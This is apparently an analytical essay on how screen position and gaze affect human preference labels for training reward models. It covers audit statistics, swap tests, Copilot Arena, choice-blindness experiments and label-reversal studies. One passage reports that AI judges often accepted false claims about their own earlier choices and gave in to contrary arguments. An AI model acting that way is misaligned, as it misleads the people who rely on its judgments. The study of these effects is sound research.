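The baseline is a new run of GazeReward rather than a model trained on text alone, so the table shows only what spreading adds to predicted gaze. The baseline's results also vary a lot between runs. The 6.3-point difference in the first row has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, based only on the variation between runs.

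The new runs also cast some doubt on the original result. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had reported almost the same averages in the same GazeConcat settings (69.0% and 69.3%), but from three runs that varied by less than a point. Those averages were three to four points higher than with text alone. If accuracy can vary by four or five points between runs, three runs are too few to establish a gain of that size.

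Lee and colleagues point out that the learned spread usually extends further to the right, like human vision in reading. But the asymmetry adds little accuracy. Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat reached 74.8% with the asymmetric spread and 74.2% when they forced the spread to be equal on both sides. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread extended further to the left. A simpler explanation for the spread's benefit is that averaging over neighbours smooths out errors in the predicted reading times, which would also make training more stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains the smaller variation between runs.

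The largest gain came on UltraFeedback, where an AI model rated the answers. Those ratings involved no human eye movements, so the gain can't come from recovering how a person read the answers. It may come from better use of the text.

### What predicted gaze leaves out

These reading times are predicted from the text alone, so an answer gets the same values whether the rater saw it on the left or the right, first or last. The values also stay the same if a tired rater stopped after the first paragraph. A GazeReward model therefore can't use gaze to detect or correct position bias in its training labels, even if raters did look more at one side.

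GazeReward's two predictors were trained on recordings of people reading sentences, news and a novel, not of raters comparing answers. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared one of the predictors with recordings of raters. The predicted difference in total reading time between chosen and rejected answers was 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 in the recordings. Among answers that three participants had read, the differences in the recordings were statistically significant, but none of the predicted differences were.

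Real recordings contain traces of layout. Chang and colleagues trained a model on mouse and gaze measures, recorded separately for the left and right answers, and it predicted 64% of the workers' choices, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. Part of this gain is inflated because the researchers used all the data, including the test examples, to select the 50 most useful measures. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The approach also requires a person to read every new answer, so it can't replace a reward model that scores thousands of answers without human help.

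### Predicting the labels better

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with recorded choices, and a model can predict choices very well even if they were poor ones. If a rater picked an answer by tossing a coin, then looked at it and clicked, the last fixation would predict every label, even though the labels contained no information about quality. Similarly, if raters favour the right-hand answer, a model that is given the answers' positions can predict their labels better by copying the bias.

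In Chang and colleagues' data, predicting preferences more accurately didn't always lead to better training. They used several versions of their model to predict preferences, trained eight small language models on the predictions with direct preference optimisation, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the language models' answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average improvement in score over the same language models before this training.

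| Information used to predict the workers' choices | Accuracy | Improvement in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Selected measures, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected measures, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Selected measures, with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse measures made the predictions of the workers' choices slightly more accurate, and the best of any version, but roughly halved the improvement in the trained models, from 0.35 to 0.19. The researchers think the model learned noise from the webcam recordings, which particularly hurt longer answers. However, the difference between the two improvements is only about twice its standard error, and an AI judge has biases of its own.

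## Measuring whether screen position changes human labels

A team that controls its own labelling page can measure position bias by placing the answers at random and counting how often raters choose each position. Results from such tests range from almost no bias, among paid raters comparing chatbot answers, to 86% of choices going to the top suggestion in a tool for programmers.

### Randomising and counting

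The page should randomize which answer goes on the left (or on top) separately for each pair and each rater. The answers on the left will then be as good, on average, as those on the right, so raters who judge only the content will choose the left one about half the time. If the share of left choices differs from half by more than chance can explain, position is affecting the labels.

The page also has to store the position with the label, because the usual training record leaves it out and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Storing the width of the browser window also helps, because a page that shows two answers side by side on a large screen may stack them on a phone.

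Randomly naming the answers A and B after raters have chosen can't show whether screen position affected their choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did this with 27,734 chat comparisons from three existing datasets and report that humans preferred the second answer (B) "almost exactly 50%" of the time. The shuffling would produce a figure of about 50% even if the original raters had clicked on the right-hand answer 70% of the time, so the figure isn't evidence against position bias.

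Once the positions are recorded, the auditor leaves out ties and divides the number of choices for one side by the number of decided comparisons. The auditor should also check that each model's answers appeared about equally often on each side, because a programming error in the randomisation can look just like a bias in the raters.

The overall share of right-side choices shows only a bias that raters have in common, so an even split doesn't prove that position has no effect. If half the raters lean left and the other half lean right equally, the total is 50% and many labels are still wrong. The auditor can check for this by comparing the share for each rater. Among raters with no side habit who give 100 labels each, the share choosing the right will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A standard deviation of 11 points would mean that raters' underlying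 habits vary with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### How many labels an audit needs

Small biases take a lot of labels to detect. Suppose the true share choosing one side is p, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from 50% at the usual 0.05 level. The number of labels needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the bias. For a share of 52%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.02, which gives 70², or about 4,900 labels. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

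| True share choosing one side | Equivalent Bradley-Terry score difference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 53% | 0.12 | 2,200 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |

These numbers are valid only if the labels are independent, as if each came from a different person. Ten labels from one rater are weaker evidence than ten labels from ten raters. If one rater has a habit of clicking on the right, most of that rater's labels will reflect it, but they won't show whether the habit is common.

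To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ (rho) is the correlation between labels from the same rater. Suppose the rate of choosing the right-hand side varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then ρ is 0.1²/0.25, or 0.04. With ten labels per rater, the multiplier is 1.36, so the audit needs about 6,700 labels from 670 raters. With 100 labels per rater, it is 4.96, and the audit needs about 24,300 labels from 243 raters. With fewer than about 200 raters, no number of labels would be enough. A company with 30 full-time raters can measure precisely how they behave, but can't tell whether the next 30 it hires will behave the same way.

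### Close pairs

If screen position mainly affects choices between answers that are close in quality, the bias is harder to detect when all pairs are counted together. Suppose that raters choose the right-hand answer 60% of the time when two answers are very close, and that position makes no difference otherwise. If a fifth of the pairs are close, raters choose the right-hand answer in only 52% of all pairs, and an auditor needs 4,900 labels to detect the bias. Counting only the close pairs, the auditor needs about 190 labels, which a batch of 950 would supply. The auditor should therefore report close pairs separately, and decide what counts as close before looking at the results.

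The definition of a closely matched pair shouldn't depend on the label under examination. It is safer to use pairs whose answers received equal grades from other raters, or similar scores from a reward model that reads one answer at a time. Using the pairs that a rater called "slightly better" is riskier because position might itself push the rater from "no real difference" to "slightly better", or from "slightly better" to "better".

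The auditor can also add pairs in which one answer is clearly better, such as a correct solution and the same solution with an error in it. If raters choose the better answer more often when it is on the left, position is affecting their accuracy as well as their preferences.

### The swap test

Suppose raters in a swap test see 500 pairs in both arrangements. They choose the same answer both times for 340 pairs, the right-hand side both times for 100, and the left-hand side both times for 60. They therefore choose the right-hand side in 540 of 1,000 choices, or 54%.

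The evidence for a shared bias is the imbalance between 100 and 60. If raters had no common leaning, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand tests. In the other 340 pairs, raters chose the same answer both times, and therefore each side once, so these pairs cancel out. This is why the swap test needs fewer labels than simple counting. If raters keep to the same side in 32% of pairs, as here, and the pairs are independent, about 1,570 pairs (3,140 labels) are enough to detect an overall share of 52% for one side.

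Not all 160 same-side choices are evidence of bias, since a rater who tosses a coin each time will choose the same side twice in half of all pairs. To measure how often raters change their minds, the auditor should show some other pairs twice without swapping the positions. If raters switch to the other answer in 20% of those pairs but in 32% of the swapped ones, position probably explains the extra 12 points. This comparison also detects raters who favor opposite sides, whose biases can cancel out in the overall share.

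The main difficulty is that a rater who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, which makes the bias look smaller than it is. Leaving several days between the two showings reduces this problem. Giving the swapped pair to a different rater removes it, but differences in taste between the two raters then add noise.

### Published figures for chat answers

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data of Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second answer won 53.3% of the 7,118 decided tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 52.1% to 54.4%, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation.

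Each of these results combines labels from several raters, which can enlarge a shared bias. If three people each choose the second of two equally good answers 52.2% of the time, the majority will choose it 53.3% of the time. Individual raters may therefore be less biased than the published figure suggests.

The raters also graded each answer separately for helpfulness and again favored the second, which got the higher grade in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first. The second answers may have been better, or being read last may have raised their grades as well as the raters' preference for them, since raters gave both in the same sitting. Without random assignment, these totals cannot separate the two causes. Even if position explains the whole gap, it corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.13.

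De Langis and colleagues placed the answers left and right at random for PreferRead, their dataset of raters who read with the mouse. They found no significant preference for the first or the second answer (chi-square 0.29, P = 0.593). They give no percentage, but we can work one out if they tested against an even split. Chi-square is then 4n(p − 0.5)², where n is the number of choices and p is the share won by the side chosen more often. The data contain about 2,940 trials, so p is about 50.5%, give or take 1.8 points. The chi-square value doesn't show which side was chosen more often.

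If raters' habits vary as much as in the earlier example with ten labels each, the margin of error widens from 1.8 to about 2.1 points. The data therefore make a common bias of more than about 3 points unlikely, but a bias of 1 or 2 points is still possible.

Two features of the study could have hidden some bias. The researchers removed the 1.9% of trials in which raters had read less than a tenth of the words, and raters who haven't read the answers are especially likely to click on a favourite side. But even if the side that was slightly ahead had been chosen in all of those trials, its share would have risen only to about 51.4%. The blurred page is a bigger concern, because raters have to uncover each answer deliberately and may compare them more carefully than they would on an ordinary page. However, PreferRead's raters often disagreed with each other, which suggests that many of the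 pairs were close. If position strongly affected choices between close pairs on this page, the effect should have shown up in the total.

### When position and quality go together

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, shows a much larger imbalance. Excluding ties, raters preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation, because the raters were experienced, spent an average of 12 minutes on each example and had to justify every choice in writing.

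A's win rate of 58% to 64% could also come from how the researchers built the pairs. Five models each answered every instruction, which gives ten possible pairs. If a program listed the models in a fixed order and always called the earlier one A, the first model would be A in all four of its pairs. If that model won three quarters of those comparisons and the other six pairs split evenly, A would win 60% of the time with no position bias. Unless the sides were assigned at random, the 58% to 64% can't count as evidence of a position effect.

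Multiple-choice tests can have the same problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary people difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, with the options in a numbered list. Individual participants chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. If the correct answer were always option 1, people would also have chosen the first option 38.3% of the time, and nobody could tell how much of that came from knowledge and how much from a habit of picking the first option. Shuffling the options would separate the two, because people who knew the correct answer would choose it wherever it appeared, while people choosing out of habit would still pick option 1.

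In another part of the study, participants saw an AI model's two most likely answers before giving their own. Xu and colleagues found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. This could be a position effect, but if the model's best guess usually came first, trusting the first suggestion was also a sensible strategy that would sometimes lead people to discount a correct second one.

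### Copilot Arena

The largest position effect in a randomised comparison of AI outputs comes from Copilot Arena, a free extension for a popular code editor (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When a programmer pauses, the extension shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, each written by a different AI model. The programmer can press tab to insert the top suggestion, press shift+tab to insert the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each insertion counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code. The extension waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, puts them in random order and logs which was on top.

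In an early blog post, Arena, the organisation behind the tool, reported that 82% of accepted suggestions were the top one. Chi and colleagues later reported 86%, in a dataset of 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The order was random, so the top suggestions were no better on average. A share of 86% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.8, 14 times the value for the HelpSteer2 data.

Tab is the easier keystroke, and programmers already use it to accept code in similar tools. Chi and colleagues think users were not simply pressing it by reflex, because they took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and accept it without looking at the other.

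Another of their results supports this possibility. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were very similar, as we would expect if they were comparing them, but similarity made no such difference when users chose the top one. Many of the users who chose the top suggestion may not have been comparing the two, since they were trying to write a program and could accept a usable first suggestion without judging which was better.

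If so, gaze could matter here in a way the laboratory experiments did not test. Those experiments made people look at both options and varied how long they looked, with an average effect of about 4 points. A programmer who doesn't read the bottom suggestion can't choose it on its merits. An eye tracker would show how often programmers skip it.

The early data also show that position affects some models more than others:

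| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 12.8% |

The two models look almost equal in the top position, but at the bottom users accepted Claude's suggestions nearly twice as often as the other model's. Arena had no explanation when it published these figures. Perhaps quality matters mainly to users who read both suggestions, and these users are a larger share of those who choose the bottom one. A single position term would not fit the figures well, because it would require the difference between the models to be the same in both positions. In Bradley-Terry terms, the difference is about 0.7 at the bottom and 0.1 at the top.

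Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any one model, but it doesn't restore the information lost when users ignore a suggestion. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only the votes for the second suggestion. They reasoned that a user who accepts the first may never have seriously considered the second, while a user who accepts the second has probably looked at both.

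The filter makes each remaining vote more trustworthy, but it removes about six votes in seven and over-represents pairs in which the second suggestion was good enough to win despite voters' tendency to pick the first. The second suggestion is also the winner in every remaining pair, so an AI judge that always answered "second" would score 100% if it saw each pair only in the original order. Mittal and colleagues avoided this by showing the judges each pair in both orders.

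We can't tell from the size of the bias whether the place on the screen or the key causes it. The developers could test this by making tab insert the bottom suggestion for a random half of users. If the preference moved to the bottom, the key would be the main cause. Copilot Arena also lets users highlight existing code, describe the change they want and see two versions in left and right panels. Arena reports about 3,000 votes for these edits, with the sides randomised, but not how often users chose each side. That many votes would be enough to detect a share of about 53% for one side, which would show whether the bias persists when users have deliberately asked for a change.

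### Astronomical images that look alike

The best evidence that position matters more when options are similar comes from a study of photographs, *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025). Thirty paid reviewers compared 2,098 images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Each page showed a reference image at the start of every row, followed by other images in random order. The images on a page became more alike with each of the project's three phases.

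| Phase | Images to compare with the reference | Task | Accuracy when an exact match was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Mark all similar images | 96.3% |
| 2 | 6 | Choose the most similar | 90.8% |
| 3 | 3 | Choose the most similar | 84.7% |

In all three phases, reviewers favoured images in the positions nearest the reference image. The bias grew in the later phases and was clearest in the third. White and Peek suspect that reviewers chose the nearest image when none seemed better than the rest. As a check, about 3% of the pages included a copy of the reference image among the options, and some of these copies were rotated in phases 2 and 3. Reviewers' accuracy in finding the copy depended on its position, so the bias also affected questions with a correct answer.

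Besides the change in similarity between phases, the number of options fell, and the task changed after phase 1. The nearest image was also the first in its row, so the study can't show whether reviewers favoured nearness to the reference or the first place. The prompt on a labelling page plays a similar role to the reference image. If two answers are stacked below the prompt, the top one is both first and nearest.

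White and Peek consider the practical effect small. They calculated how similar two images were from the whole network of comparisons, in which each image appeared many times in different places, so the position errors mostly averaged out. A reward model is less protected from these errors because a typical pair of answers appears in only one task. White and Peek also say they would probably have changed the design if they had noticed the bias earlier, which is a good reason to audit the first few thousand labels instead of waiting for the finished dataset.

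### AI judges

Many developers now use AI models as judges, and these have position biases too, though not always in the same direction. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their twelve AI judges tended to favour the first answer, by an amount that varied with the language and the criterion. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, the AI judges saw the answers in random order and favoured the second. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Mittal and colleagues tested judges on programming tasks and compared their overall accuracy with their accuracy on pairs where swapping the answers did not change the verdict. Most general-purpose models were 8 to 25 points more accurate on those pairs. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the latest models may do better. Swap tests are much easier with an AI judge than with a person, because a program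 can ask the question in both orders and the model won't remember the first.

### What goes with large and small effects

| Data | Position favoured | Share of decided choices | Were positions random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferRead | Neither, clearly | About 50.5% | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Second | 53.3% | Stronger models may have come second more often |
| PRIMEAPE | A | 58 to 64%, except on safety | Unclear |
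| Copilot Arena, early votes | Top | 82% | Yes |
| Copilot Arena, later votes | Top | 86% | Yes |

Only PreferRead and Copilot Arena give a percentage that we can attribute to position with any confidence. PreferRead found a small effect among raters who were paid to compare answers, were told to read both carefully and had to uncover the text to read it. Both answers were equally easy to choose. Copilot Arena found a large effect among users who were busy with their own work, could choose quickly by stopping at the first usable suggestion and had an easier key for the top one, which worked as the default. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

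The bias shared by paid raters comparing chat answers is probably between zero and about three percentage points. This range averages easy and hard pairs, and the Hubble study suggests it is too low when the options are nearly alike. Developers often create such pairs by sampling two answers from the same model, and they should check the labels on those pairs first.

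## Whether a stable preference lies behind each label

To correct a biased label, we need to know what it should have been. If a rater chose the left answer because of the layout, the correct label is presumably the one they would have given without that influence. But raters always see the answers in some layout and read them in some order, and they may have had no preference before they started reading.

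### Two readings of a gaze effect

Suppose a labelling page makes raters look longer at the left answer, and they choose it 54% of the time when the two answers are equally good. On one interpretation, the raters already had a preference, or had none, and the page distorted what they reported. The score difference in the Bradley-Terry model then represents the preference and the position term represents the distortion, so subtracting the position term gives the unbiased result.

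On the other reading, looking at an answer helped to form the preference, as Shimojo and Simion claim for faces. A rater who chose the left answer did prefer it when they clicked, but might have come to prefer the other one just as sincerely if the answers had been swapped. There is no earlier preference to recover in that case. We could define the unbiased label as the choice a rater would make after giving both answers equal attention, but we would still have to decide whether equal attention means equal time per answer or equal time per word.

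A swap test can't tell these readings apart, because it only shows that the choice followed the position. Asking the rater again later is more informative. A rater who just clicked the nearer button should often disagree with the label a minute later, whereas a preference formed by looking should last at least briefly. It may not last long, though. Simon (2008) found that shifts in preference during a decision had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A rater could sincerely hold a preference when clicking and no longer hold it by the time a developer trains on the label.

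### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while answering the question instead of retrieving it from memory. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, much of which comes from gambling. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

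- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

A safer bet and a riskier bet were each worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But they put a higher price on the riskier bet 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the riskier one.

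Later experiments suggest that these reversals happen because naming a price, which is an amount of money, makes people think about how much they could win, while choosing makes them think more about their chance of winning. The researchers traced most of the reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, but they did not conclude that people's choices showed their true preferences and their prices were mistaken. Similarly, if raters choose differently when the answers change sides, the difference alone doesn't show which choice is biased.

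Slovic illustrates the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire is the best model for choices between complex or unfamiliar options. Preferences are not always this unstable, however. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeatedly made the same kind of decision, got feedback and lost money for being inconsistent. Raters also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, but for many pairs of answers nobody can tell them which was better.

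The best-known case of position shaping a choice was discovered by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence shoppers with the smell of clothes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

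Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people have little insight into what influences their choices. Newell and Shanks (2014) disagree in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers examined the stockings from left to right, and they may have followed a simple rule of preferring each new pair unless it was worse than the last. With identical pairs, this rule always leads to the one on the far right. A shopper who followed it would be correct to say that they chose based on quality, since position only determined the order of the comparisons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

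On either account, asking raters whether position influenced them is a poor way to find out. A rater who follows the rule that Newell and Shanks describe will always choose the second of two equally good answers and sincerely say they chose it for its quality. We know the stockings were equally good, but we usually don't know whether two different chatbot answers are.

### Answers from people with no opinion

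People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine people's ratings. They classify non-attitudes as carrying no information about what people value, constructed preferences as carrying some, and genuine preferences as carrying the most. They treat task failures, such as a rater misreading a response, as a separate category.

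In one example, a person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers class this as a non-attitude, because there is little in the exchange to have an opinion about. Another person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers class this as a constructed preference, because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive. The classification therefore depends largely on the researchers' view of what people could reasonably have opinions about.

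Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from systematic variation, in which responses change with something a reward model should not learn, such as wording or order. Their analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, shows why the distinction matters. For this dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Some pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words:

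| Request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering software | 22.2% of people | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% of people | 79.6 | 64.7 |

People were about equally inconsistent on both requests. For the software request, the differences almost cancelled out. For the reactor request, the first wording raised the average by 15 points, and collecting more ratings of that wording would not remove the shift. Position can also produce differences that cancel out if raters favour different sides, or shift the average if they favour the same side. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for order effects but did not vary order or position themselves.

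Their most prominent result is that removing the more inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a higher ratio meant more inconsistency. They then split people at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group, and checked whether most of each five rated a prompt above 50.

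The 18.6% figure is probably too high. The paper's appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, which is 11.3% of 150. It changed on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons.

The measure is also questionable, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice and the prompts within a theme were meant to differ in harm. A person who rated every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 would have a ratio of 0, while a person who rated the mild prompts in both themes 20 and the serious ones 90 would have a ratio of about 1. The filter would keep the first person and remove the second, who paid more attention to the request in each prompt.

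Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The filter therefore changes whose views count, but this doesn't show that the remaining views are more genuine. Some verdicts would also change if only a random half voted, especially since Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, but the paper does not make that comparison. It also leaves open whether such filtering improves reward models.

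### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

If raters have firm preferences, they should notice when someone replaces the answer they chose with the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 online raters, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers shown side by side. For half the pairs, a second page then showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a written reason. Four times per rater, this page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that called it the rater's choice.

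Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 raters, 39 reported none of their four swaps. One rater chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate for stating that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

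| What the written reason referred to | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

More than a third of the reasons still fitted the original choice. These raters seem to have remembered why they chose an answer without noticing that the page now showed a different one. Only a fifth of the reasons were clearly based on the substitute. AI models sorted most of the reasons, so these shares are approximate.

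A rater who misses a swap may still have a preference, since they may remember that one answer was clearer without remembering its wording. The 91% doesn't measure wrong labels, because the page recorded each choice before making the swap. Wu did not vary the layout or track gaze, so the experiment can't show whether either affects what raters choose. It does show that a fluent written reason is weak evidence for a label, even though many projects, including NVIDIA's, ask raters to explain their choices in writing. Wu also cites research in which people whose choices between faces were swapped tended to favor the swapped-in faces later, which suggests that believing one has chosen something can help create a preference for it.

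AI judges don't avoid the problem entirely. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models often relied on their own written reasoning to detect the false claim. When they first gave only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to mislead. When Wu instead stated a model's choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Most of these models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

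### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset and training two small reward models on them. As a measure of signal, Wu used the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in a test set with unaltered labels. The signal fell by half when 16% of the training labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed much less, as the results for the smaller model show:

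| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The Bradley-Terry model explains why the score differences shrink first. Suppose raters choose answer A 80% of the time, and someone reverses a random 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the recorded choices. Because this is still a majority, a reward model can still rank the pair correctly, but the score difference falls from log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75.

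Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the model's preference changed on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Wu could detect this damage by comparing the model with one trained on the original labels, but a developer usually has no such model.

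To see whether the damage affected a chatbot's answers, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this selection improved the answers. With 50% reversed, it was no better than picking at random, although the scores the reward model gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. Wu judged the answers with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, so the test measures departure from that model's judgments, not from what people would prefer.

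Reversing labels did the most damage on pairs with similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences, the signal almost disappeared and the smaller model's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed its preferences on 23%. Pairs with similar scores aren't necessarily the ones that raters find hard, but the result is a reason to worry about position bias, which also seems strongest when options are alike.

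However, Wu reversed far more labels than a page layout is likely to. In the earlier example, position raised the right-hand answer's share to 60% in the closest fifth of pairs, which changed only 2% of all labels.

### Ambivalence or a coin toss

An inconsistent rater may be ambivalent. One answer might be warmer and the other more precise, and the rater may care more about warmth on some days than on others. A probability can represent this ambivalence. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75% corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1.

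*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. (Observers in the Caltech face experiment reversed 23.3% of their choices after a day.) Agreement was 73.9% when the first judgment was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers then used only the stronger preferences for their reward model. This removes some noise, along with any weak preferences that are real.

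Two kinds of rater could produce the 68%. One kind has an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer in every pair, and so makes the same choice twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The other has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random between the two answers on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2, also 68%. Showing each pair a third time would not distinguish them, because both would make three identical choices on 52% of pairs. With four showings, the first kind would choose each answer twice on 15% of pairs and the second kind on 24%. About 175 pairs would usually be enough to detect that difference, if raters did not remember their earlier answers.

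For a reward model trained on balanced data, the difference between real indifference and a random choice matters less than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, because both imply equal scores. It matters more when one model's answers usually appear on the same side of the screen, because a habit of choosing that side then looks like a preference for that model.

The probability also depends on the layouts used to measure it. Suppose raters choose answer A 90% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. A wins 75% of the labels if the two orders are equally common, but 84% if A is on the left four times out of five. Both figures accurately describe what raters chose, so we have to decide how much each layout should count before picking one.

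### What a corrected label could mean

The average over both orders is the easiest standard to apply, because it doesn't depend on whether raters had a preference before they saw the page. The result still depends on the scale used. In the last example, averaging the two probabilities gives 75%, while averaging the two score differences (2.20 and 0.41) gives 1.30, or 79%. The average can also be a tie when the rater never felt indifferent, as happens when a rater strongly prefers whichever answer comes first.

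Averaging a rater's choices across both orders can also hide a mistake. Suppose answer A is well written but has a serious error in its last paragraph, while answer B is plain and correct. A rater who reads A first stops before the error, skims B and chooses A. When B comes first, the same rater reads both to the end, finds the error and chooses B. The average is a tie, but B is better. Here the right standard is to count only choices made after reading both answers in full.

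Reading every answer in full doesn't remove every effect of order, since raters still read one answer last. The shoppers could examine all four pairs of stockings, but they still favoured the last. Requiring full reading may also be the wrong standard if the aim is to predict what users will like, because many users don't read to the end.

The third standard is the choice a rater makes on reflection, after a delay, knowing the arguments for both answers and having seen the answers in both orders. A delay should help if the shifts that Simon observed also occur in raters. Asking for reasons may help less, because Wu's raters readily defended answers they had rejected. Reflection also constructs preferences, and the instructions and arguments that raters receive will shape the result. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should accept this and work as architects building a defensible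 judgment, not as archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

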